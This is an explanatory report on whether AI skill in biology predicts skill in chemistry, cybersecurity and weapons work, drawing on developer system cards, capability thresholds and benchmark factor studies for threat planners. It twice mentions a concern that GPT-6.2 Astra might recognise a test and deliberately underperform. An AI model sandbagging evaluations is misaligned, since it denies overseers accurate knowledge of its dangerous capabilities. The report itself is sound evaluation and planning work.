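# Whether AI skill in biology carries over to chemistry, cybersecurity and military fields, and what this means for threat scenarios

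## The question, and five things transfer can mean

AI developers test their models for skills that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and they do so more in biology than in most other fields. Ministries, companies and emergency services can use the results to plan against threats. If a planner learns that a new model is very strong in biology, what should she conclude about its skill in chemistry, hacking, or work on nuclear and conventional weapons?

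People disagree about whether AI skill in biology transfers to other fields, but "transfer" can mean at least five different relations between fields, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Planners need to distinguish them to know whether to worry about the next big model, one laboratory's training plans, or what a graduate student could do in a month.

The question of whether AI skill in biology carries over to other fields came up in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's news report *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) says the company rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High", one level lower, for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's safety document for the release, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers biology and cybersecurity under separate headings with separate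 tests. Whether the biology result could have predicted the cybersecurity result depends on what the ratings measure and on what, if anything, connects the two skills.

### Models and tests

GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model. Its developers trained it on text, code and other data from many fields, and it can draft a contract, fix a program and answer questions about viruses. Developers train a specialised biological model on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and it does little besides predict or design such data.

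*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, defines "biological AI model" more broadly, as any model that either learned from substantial quantities of biological data or can manipulate such data in a meaningful way. That definition now covers some general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. The narrower definition is still more useful here, because a claim about skill across fields rarely holds for both specialized biological models and general-purpose ones. For example, a protein model cannot write a phishing email, however good it gets at designing proteins.

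Some models that look specialised are general-purpose, including GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for life-science work. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has headings for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as for genomics and medicinal chemistry. A model that only predicts how proteins fold would not need the headings for cybersecurity and self-improvement.

The two kinds of model also worry people for different reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts. Several participants thought that general-purpose models let more people attempt work that used to need years of training. Others pointed to specialised design tools, which may extend what an already skilled group can do.

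A capability test is any procedure for finding out what a model can do. Pannu and colleagues mention automated tasks such as multiple-choice questions, "red-teaming" (in which people or other models try to draw harmful abilities out of the model), and randomised trials in which only some participants get the AI. Automated tests have become much more ambitious than multiple choice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model gets the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Another test, EUREKA-Bench, has the model invent and program new prediction methods for computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty.

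A model could do well on Bio-Probe because it has learned a lot of biology or because it weighs evidence well, and a good score on EUREKA-Bench must depend partly on programming skill. So a "biology score" partly measures skills that have little to do with biology.

Randomised trials measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI help than with the other resources they have. The result therefore depends on what those other resources are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one general-purpose model, includes a small chemistry trial that compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

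The same document also reports an exercise in which Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but this figure was not measured with a control group.

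Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought clean estimates of uplift were hard to get even in biology, because so much depends on unwritten laboratory know-how and access to equipment. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

### From a test result to a threshold

To decide how to respond to a test result, developers write threat scenarios, which describe how a given actor could use given capabilities to cause a given harm. (OpenAI and Anthropic both call them threat models.) From a scenario, developers derive a capability threshold, a level of dangerous skill, defined in advance, at which they require themselves to adopt stronger safeguards. A dangerous capability that appears in none of the scenarios will normally have no threshold.

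OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical ones carry a real risk of opening "a qualitatively new threat vector", a route to such harm that nobody has had before. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High must have safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must have them during development. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

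| Threshold | Who acts | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A novice with a basic technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or the model with tools and equipment | For the expert, "a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; for the model, the full production cycle of a biological threat with no human intervention |
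| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | An attacker | An end to the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model with tools | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or novel attacks carried out from a high-level goal alone |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Power to "significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential |
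| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Power to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back novel weapons |

OpenAI was still using the cybersecurity wording in September 2026, when it restated both conditions for Critical before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such a model more plainly as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". The definitions may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

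As the middle column of the table shows, the two ratings measure different things. High in biology concerns how much a novice gains from the model, while Critical in cybersecurity concerns what the model can do without a human operator. GPT-6.2 Astra's ratings therefore don't show that it is better at hacking than at biology, and a planner can't use them to calculate a gap or infer a trend between the two fields.

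OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, so a model can meet the High threshold for biology without adding anything to what people could already get from last year's model.

A company may give a model a rating without having established that it has the capability. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Anthropic likewise treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it says it is difficult to be fully confident either way. It judged the model short of CB-2 but called this much less clear than for earlier models. A planner who hears "High in biology" therefore learns that a company chose to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. That is useful to know, but she shouldn't treat it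 as a measurement when inferring what the model can do in chemistry or hacking.

### Why biology

Biology got the most attention mainly because its worst case is so bad. A pathogen that spreads from person to person can go on doing harm long after its release, and to people far from the target. Pannu and colleagues contrast this with toxins and pathogens that don't spread, which can injure large groups but cause self-limiting harm. They recommend that evaluators start with anything that could cause a pandemic, and admit this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents.

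Biology also had a head start because scientists and officials had argued for decades about dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends, and had worked out which kinds of experiment deserve special care. Pannu and colleagues propose basing AI tests on those categories. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 also made hazardous biological capabilities a prominent part of its evaluation plans, but a new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

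OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological capability only as an area for further research, although nuclear weapons would seem comparably severe. It notes the complexity of handling classified information, and tests are hard to write when the correct answers are secret.

None of these reasons depends on biology being a good guide to other fields. The closest is a footnote in the OpenAI framework. Because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, the company prioritizes biology tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biology and chemistry category. This may be a sensible way to allocate effort, but it means that a rating of "High in biology and chemistry" may rest on the company's assumption that biology results indicate chemistry ability, not on tests showing that the model is strong in chemistry.

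### Five relations

When people say that skill in biology transfers to another field, they may mean any of the following five relations. A pair of fields may show several of them at once, but each produces evidence that the other four don't.

Under *common cause*, skill in two fields rises together because both depend on the same general capability, such as following a long chain of reasoning or catching one's own mistakes. For example, a pupil whose reading improves over the summer gets better marks in history and physics, even though the teaching hasn't changed. Comparing models with the same level of general capability can reveal common cause. If it is the only relation between the fields, the link disappears in this comparison, and models that are better at biology are no more likely to be better at hacking. Under the other relations, some link remains. Researchers who correlate scores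 across fields without making this comparison can't tell from a high correlation alone whether common cause is the full explanation.

*Training transfer.* Training a model in one field changes its performance in another, for better or worse. To test for this, researchers can train one copy of a model further on biology and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then test both in cybersecurity. Without the unrelated training, the experiment may only show that more training helps. If the two copies perform differently on questions that involve no biology, the biology training caused the difference. This counts as transfer even if the biology training worked by improving the model's general reasoning. If the two skills are related only because both depend on general capability, biology training that leaves general capability unchanged would not affect cybersecurity performance, and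 the test would find no transfer.

*Shared subject matter* means that two fields use some of the same facts and techniques, so knowing one is partly knowing the other. Someone who reads Spanish, for example, can understand much of a Portuguese newspaper without any lessons. A model's skill in one field then helps it in the other only on questions that use the shared material. The advantage disappears when an examiner removes those questions, whereas an advantage from training transfer, as tested above, would remain. The overlap exists between the fields whether or not AI does, so a human biologist taking a chemistry exam should show the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

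*Method reuse* means that people take a method or model built for one field and apply it to another. Someone has to decide to do this and then adapt the method or model, perhaps with new data, altered software, retraining or a different goal. Before that work, a test of the original model in the second field would find no skill. If the transfer came from shared subject matter, the model would already have some.

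*Chaining* occurs when skill in one field helps someone get something they need in another. For example, a man who speaks fluent Japanese can order a motorcycle part that his monolingual neighbour can't. He gets his motorcycle running without becoming a better mechanic. Chaining changes what people can get done in the second field without changing their scores there. Blocking the handover is a way to confirm it. If the part never arrives, the man loses his advantage, though both his skills are intact.

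Chaining is easy to overlook in AI because the pieces may belong to different models. Pannu and colleagues cite early signs that language models can help people operate specialised biological models, which would otherwise take considerable expertise. The language model's skill with software and instructions then gives its user a design ability that the language model itself may lack. OpenAI's protein work is a milder example. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to five targets, but specialised models had helped to supply sequences and to choose which candidates to test. The binding results should therefore be credited to the combination of models, even where the designs were GPT-6.2's own.

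### Two hard cases

A model's scores in two fields can rise together without skill carrying over from one to the other. Suppose a laboratory adds a large programme of biology training and a separate programme of hacking practice to the same model, and the new release does much better in both fields. An observer who sees only the scores might conclude that the two gains have a common cause, or that the biology training improved the model's cybersecurity skill, when each programme may have improved only its own field.

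Neither is right. The skills rose together because the laboratory paid for both. A statistician could correctly call the laboratory's decision a common cause, but the relation defined above requires general capability to have caused both gains, and here it didn't. The case therefore falls under none of the five relations. A developer that spends on both fields in every release will produce a strong correlation between them without any transfer, and this pattern can persist for years.

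A laboratory could test whether biology training improves hacking by training one version of the model with the biology programme only and seeing whether its hacking score changes. Outsiders can't do that, but they can test the release in fields nobody trained it for, such as contract law or crossword puzzles. If it has improved there too, general capability has probably risen and may account for some of the hacking gain. If only biology and hacking have improved, separate training in each is the more likely explanation.

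OpenAI works on the fields separately. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 the company released a model built to find and exploit security flaws, less than a week after the addendum for its life-science model GPT-Rosalind-6. Cybersecurity and biology skills also don't always improve together. Infobae reported that in an OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In biology, SecureBio's independent assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found "mixed changes relative to earlier models" and no distinct step up.

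In this release, hacking skill appears to have jumped while biology skill stayed about the same, which is hard to explain if general capability alone drives both. I give this only moderate weight because biology scores can stay flat for other reasons.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's own results and noted that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High capability threshold and rose slightly overall on those for Critical. thezvi also worried that the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

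The other hard case starts with a specialised model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Its builders extend it to small molecules, which include most ordinary drugs, so that it also predicts how these molecules bind to a protein. The biology model now has a skill that chemists care about. This could be training transfer, if protein training taught the model something about molecules in general, or it could be shared subject matter, since the same forces hold both kinds of molecule together.

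This is mostly method reuse. The original model could not take a small molecule as input, and would not have gained that ability if its builders hadn't rewritten the software and trained it on new data. OpenAI makes the general point that specialised models can't easily accept new kinds of information without such changes. Shared subject matter also contributed, because it made the extension worth trying and meant it took less work than starting afresh. Training transfer may also have helped. One test would be to train the extended design from scratch on the small-molecule data alone and see whether it does worse than the version that learned proteins first.

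Unlike the protein model, GPT-6.2 did not have to be extended for this task. OpenAI's researchers asked it where and how a small molecule would bind to a protein, and they moved between this and related tasks by changing the prompt, with no retraining. This rules out method reuse and leaves common cause, shared subject matter or training transfer as candidates. OpenAI reads the model's written reasoning as a sign that it draws on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology together, which would fit any of the three. These are the company's own results, and predicting a complete protein structure remained a weak point. The same task in the same two fields can therefore involve different kinds of transfer, depending on the kind of model that performs it.

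### What a planner can do with the difference

When general capability is the common cause of skill in several fields, a planner can use it to predict how the next general-purpose model will perform. If a release is markedly more capable across the board, she should expect it to be better at chemistry and hacking before anyone has published a test. She can't make the same prediction for a specialised model, whose biology score came from learning proteins and isn't evidence of general reasoning. If common cause is the whole link, biology also has no special value as an early warning, and a mathematics score would serve as well. Once she knows how capable a model is in general, its biology score doesn't help her predict its skill in cybersecurity.

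Method reuse depends on what people do with a model, so no test of the unmodified model can show whether it will happen. A planner has to ask whether anyone can download and alter the model, who holds suitable data in the second field, how long the adaptation would take, and whether anybody wants the result. A specialised model can be harmless outside biology for two years after its release, then become harmful because a small group spent a month adapting it. This can happen without any advance at the large AI companies that would have warned planners.

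The developer has the useful information about training transfer, namely what the model was trained on and what the same model could do before. Shared subject matter is the most stable of the five. Specialists can map the overlap between two fields once and use that map for every model until the fields change.

Chaining requires a different kind of test. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted evaluators to test models in conditions close to real use and to state what access they assume, partly because users can combine several tools and move between models. A test of one model with its tools switched off will miss a chain, however dangerous, so planners who have only such tests can't settle the question.

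## Why scores in different fields rise together

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects AI test results, compared 17 benchmarks (public tests with fixed tasks and scoring) in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was almost as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79). (Epoch AI's notes on method reverse these two figures, apparently by mistake.) The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the results don't show how closely biology scores correlate with hacking scores.

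Common cause is the simplest explanation. A small equation helps to show what it predicts and when the prediction fails.

### The one-factor model

Suppose that a model's score in a field is

score = b + a × g + e

Here g is the model's general capability, a single number that is the same in every field. The baseline b is the score a model with g = 0 would get in a given field, and the dependence a is the number of points each additional unit of g adds in that field. The field-specific part, e, covers anything that raises or lowers this particular model's score in that field, such as special training or a habit of refusing certain questions.

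Let the biology score be 20 + 20g and the cybersecurity score 10 + 15g, with e at zero. Models with g of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in biology, and 10, 25, 40 and 55 in cybersecurity. The correlation is perfect because the cybersecurity score is always three quarters of the biology score, minus 5.

If a developer gives the model with g = 1 special biology training that doesn't change g, and its biology score rises from 40 to 60, the line predicts a cybersecurity score of 40. The true score is still 25. The line was exactly right for the four original models because their biology scores differed only through g, but this model's score rose for another reason. A mathematics test would have revealed the error, because the model would still have scored like a model with g = 1.

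The correlation also depends on which models are included. If e varies independently in each field with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the two fields is about 0.78 across equal numbers of models with g of 0, 1, 2 and 3. It falls to about 0.42 if only the models with g of 2 or 3 are included, although nothing about biology or cybersecurity has changed. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and different tests may well rank those differently. Planners usually compare this year's models with each other, so the correlation that matters to them is probably weaker than the published one.

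### Factor studies of benchmark scores

Researchers can't observe g directly, so they estimate it from many models' scores on the same tests. They look for the weighted average of the tests that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. The share it accounts for is called the "variance explained". Some methods count all the variation in the scores, while others count only the variation the tests have in common, so percentages from different studies aren't always comparable.

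Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, condensed standard benchmark results into a few capability measures. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised these measures by roughly the same amount.

In the same year, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the idea in *Safetywashing* to ask whether AI safety tests measure anything other than general capability. They took the main component of scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks as their capability score and correlated it with each safety test. Many of the correlations were high. MT-Bench, which grades conversation, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capability, while the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%. More capable models also looked less safe on tests of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, where a model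 counts as safer if it gets fewer answers right. This is what common cause predicts for dangerous knowledge, but the result comes from models of the Llama-3 generation and concerns what models know, not what they can carry out.

Later studies found a similarly dominant factor in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both analysed scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. Zhu also reviews earlier work, including studies by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Maimon and colleagues.

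| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | A general factor; mean correlation between tests of 0.73 |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | Main component explains 70.8% of variance |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | Main component explains 78.3% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, explaining 75% |
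| Maimon and colleagues (2026) | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor; main component explains 79.4% |

The two 2026 studies that found a single factor used the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In addition, Zhu's 96 entries are model configurations, so one model can appear several times at different effort settings.

Researchers find anywhere from one to eight factors, partly because they use different rules for deciding how many to keep. Parallel analysis, the strict rule that Zhu used, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data would. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a main factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, but even under this rule it finds up to three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes some of the variation to the tests.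 Factors mean little unless the tests cover most of the abilities that matter, and psychologists spent decades building such a collection of tests for humans.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that much of the main factor, g, reflects model size. He analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard and found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and rose with model size. When he subtracted what size alone would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. If size fully explained g, the remaining correlation should have been near zero, so something else must also raise many scores together, perhaps better data or training methods.

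Developers mostly keep the size of their newest models secret, so Zhu used release date instead. Date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the uncertainty range for the drop included zero. As Zhu points out, newer models are better, so the adjustment also removes real progress.

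These percentages also depend on how researchers treat the scores. When Kearns converted the scores to a scale that allows for floors and ceilings, his dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 37% of the variance, before he had added size to the model. Zhu made a similar conversion, and the main factor's share rose to 91.8%. Planners therefore shouldn't treat a figure like "75% of variance" as a fixed property of AI.

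In a more useful test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, concentrating on four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid work. The plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. Three factors did better than the average with the most accurate prediction methods but worse with others. There is probably some structure beyond general capability, but it adds little to a forecast.

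### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put a number on g is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes and updates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which is close to the one-factor model with a bend in it:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark change with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

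Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible combinations, which is enough to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150.

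The method predicts benchmark scores fairly well, even though it assumes that one number can capture a model's capability, "which is of course not the case", as Ho and colleagues put it. On average, predicted scores accounted for 71% of the variation in real scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. These errors are e in the one-factor model, and they seem to match what each company works on.

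It is unclear how well the index predicts dangerous skills. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists the five groups of tests behind it as coding, mathematics, agentic work (in which the model takes many steps with tools), knowledge and writing. Epoch AI added nine benchmarks to its list in June 2026, covering cybersecurity among other fields (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026), but a benchmark on that list does not necessarily feed into the index. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the index yet be very capable in its own domain. A planner who used the index to judge a specialised biological model could therefore badly underestimate it.

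A 10-point rise in the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of extra skill. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where assumptions in the scoring set the size of each step. The index measures a tendency to score well across benchmarks, and a small rise in it could mean a large increase in what an attacker can do.

### One ability, or many separate investments

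Epoch AI's 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability. The main component explained about half of the variance, less than in the studies above, probably in part because the tests were more varied and included vision and computer use. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. The next component was barely distinguishable from noise and went with good results on agentic tasks and poor ones on vision and hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

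Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately.

Scores in different fields may rise together because they all depend on the same general ability, or because developers across the industry pay for training in several fields, such as biology and hacking, for the same release. For a planner, a large gain in mathematics is a warning about hacking under the first explanation, but under the second it is a warning only if the developer has also been paying for hacking practice.

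Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though that spending could also be producing broad gains. The Kearns result doesn't settle the matter either, because a bigger model may be better at everything or may have room for more separate skills. The truth is very likely between the two extremes, and the balance can change as developers change how they train.

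Epoch AI also suggests testing models on tasks they weren't trained for, but outsiders would struggle to choose such tasks because they don't know what was in the training data.

### Ability profiles

The most detailed evidence that models have distinct strengths comes from ADeLe, a method developed by a team led from the University of Cambridge. It was published in *Nature* on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, gives the full design.

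The team first wrote 18 scales for the abilities and knowledge a question can require, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of the natural sciences, and described each level from 0 to 5+. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. The 18 abilities make up its profile. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

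The profiles differed in ways that a single score would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Logic, abstraction and understanding other people's beliefs improved in models that work through a problem step by step before answering, including fairly small ones. This suggests that biology and hacking scores could diverge if the biology test is mostly recall, which would favour large models, and the hacking test requires long chains of steps, which would favour models trained to reason.

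Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model to test whether the ratings could predict its success. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of training. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text did as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

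Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the partners, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The earlier paper reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those models. The summary may be loosely calling AUROC "accuracy", so planners shouldn't assume that 88 in 100 predictions are correct.

ADeLe addresses a different question from the factor studies. Its predictors estimate which questions a given model will get right, while factor studies compare many models to see which do better. A strong general factor between models is compatible with large differences between questions for each model, just as the best pupil in a class may still find some exercises much harder than others. The 15 models' scores also range from 10% to 84% of questions correct, and across such a wide range the best models beat the worst on nearly everything.

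The factor studies' results depend on which models are sampled, so the factors can change when new models are added. ADeLe estimates a model's abilities from that model's own answers, which makes it a better basis for judging an unusual model, such as one with heavy extra training in a single field.

This work has not yet shown how skill in biology relates to skill in hacking. It uses one scale for knowledge of all the natural sciences, which groups biology with physics and astronomy, and another for computer science and mathematics. The questions are text only, and few require a model to act over many steps. The models tested, up to OpenAI's o1, are also much less capable than those that planners now worry about.

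### When a score misleads

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, not yet too easy, and widely used. These criteria suit an index, but developers have the most reason to train for tests that are valuable and widely used. Epoch AI acknowledges that such training can lead it to overestimate some models. The training can also make scores in different fields rise together, since a company that wants a good launch will try to improve on every benchmark it plans to report. A correlation among popular benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to skills that no company advertises.

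Tests also become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Suppose scores on the biology test in the worked example can't exceed 70. The model with g = 3 then gets 70 instead of 80, and the line predicts a cybersecurity score of 47.5 instead of the true 55. Every stronger model gets the same biology score and the same prediction, so the error is largest for the strongest models, which matter most.

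Treating each model as independent evidence overstates how much evidence there is, because models from one company share data, methods and priorities. ADeLe's 15 models came from three families. Zhu reran his analysis with one entry for each of 89 distinct models, and the main factor became even more dominant, but this removed only duplicate entries. If five companies all decide in the same year to invest in biology and hacking, dozens of models may improve at both, but the evidence would be closer to five independent cases than to dozens.

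Refusals lower a score without lowering skill. A model with g = 2 would get 60 in biology and 40 in cybersecurity. If it refuses a third of the biology questions it could have answered, it scores 40 in biology, and the line predicts 25 in cybersecurity, a dangerous underestimate. Refusals can also create a correlation among models of equal ability, if some developers train their models to refuse in both fields and others in neither. Evaluators can deal with this by counting refusals separately or testing a version that doesn't refuse. Deliberate underperformance, which thezvi worried about with GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to correct for because the wrong answers may look like honest mistakes.

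### What a planner can infer

A planner can use the correlation to forecast how a new general-purpose model will score in other fields, if the model was trained in roughly the usual way. A broad average of tests is a better basis for the forecast than biology alone, because special biology training has little effect on the average. In the worked example, other tests would put the model at g = 1, which gives the correct cybersecurity score of 25.

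In Zhu's test, forecasts of a model's score on one benchmark from its average on the others were typically off by about half a standard deviation, roughly half the error from guessing the overall mean. That is accurate enough to decide which tests to run first or whether to prepare safeguards early, but not to declare a model safe in a field where nobody has tested it, especially when the threshold may be close. The error could be larger for hacking or weapons work, since Zhu's benchmarks imitate ordinary paid work.

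A researcher can test whether biology has a special link with cybersecurity by estimating g from unrelated tests, subtracting the score it predicts in each field from the actual score, and comparing the differences. In the example, the specially trained model scores 20 points above expectation in biology and exactly as expected in cybersecurity. If models that scored above expectation in one field tended to do so in the other, the researcher would still need to rule out shared spending and refusals as causes.

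Only a training experiment could show whether teaching a model biology makes it better at hacking, because the correlation comes from comparing models that differ in size, training data, age and developer all at once.

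## What training in biology changes in other fields

Researchers can detect training transfer by comparing a model with a copy that has had extra training in one field. AI companies largely carry out this experiment whenever they adapt a general-purpose model for one profession. How much outsiders can learn from it depends on which scores they publish.

### OpenAI's life-science models

Planners looking for side effects of biology training can start with the cybersecurity section of OpenAI's safety document for GPT-Rosalind-6. To tell whether the training changed the model's cybersecurity skill, they need to compare its score with that of the general-purpose model it was built on, using the same tests and tools.

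OpenAI made that comparison for the previous model in the series but did not publish the cybersecurity scores. According to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company further trained GPT-5.5, then its main general-purpose model, on life-science material.

| Field | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 compared with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Laboratory work (Labwork Bench, unpublished data) | 63.2% against 55.8% |
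| Six tests of risky biology and chemistry skills | Equal or better on five, worse on virology troubleshooting |
| Cybersecurity | "at or below the level of GPT-5.5"; no scores |
| AI self-improvement (helping to build better AI) | No new assessment |
| Everything else | "comparable"; no scores |

The cybersecurity result, which comes from a large modern model, is evidence against training transfer. The model improved at biology but, by OpenAI's account, not at hacking. The two models had the same cybersecurity safeguards, so a difference in refusals is unlikely to have hidden a gain.

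Evaluators could still have missed a small gain. If a test has 100 hacking tasks and each model solves about half of them, the standard error (how far chance typically moves a result) is 5 percentage points for each score and about 7 for the difference between them. To detect a true gain of 3 points, evaluators would need more than 2,000 tasks, or somewhat fewer if they compared the models task by task. "At or below" could also mean that hacking skill fell slightly. Extra training in one field sometimes erodes skill in others, and without a copy of the model trained on unrelated material, evaluators can't tell whether biology helped a little while the extra training hurt.

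GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses sophisticated biology questions, and OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to. Some of the improvement in biology may therefore come from answering more questions rather than from greater skill.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 because the added biology data was unrelated. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it rests on the assumption that training doesn't transfer between unrelated fields, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

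The benefits of the training were uneven even within biology. OpenAI says it did not specifically train the model on virology or creating biological threats, and the only test on which the model did worse than GPT-5.5 was about virology. The first GPT-Rosalind also improved unevenly. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that it beat GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in one set of biology tests, and improved most at designing the materials for a DNA-cloning experiment. On a test of biological data analysis, it scored 0.751 to GPT-5.4's 0.732. If life-science training does so little for some parts of biology, a large effect on hacking would be surprising.

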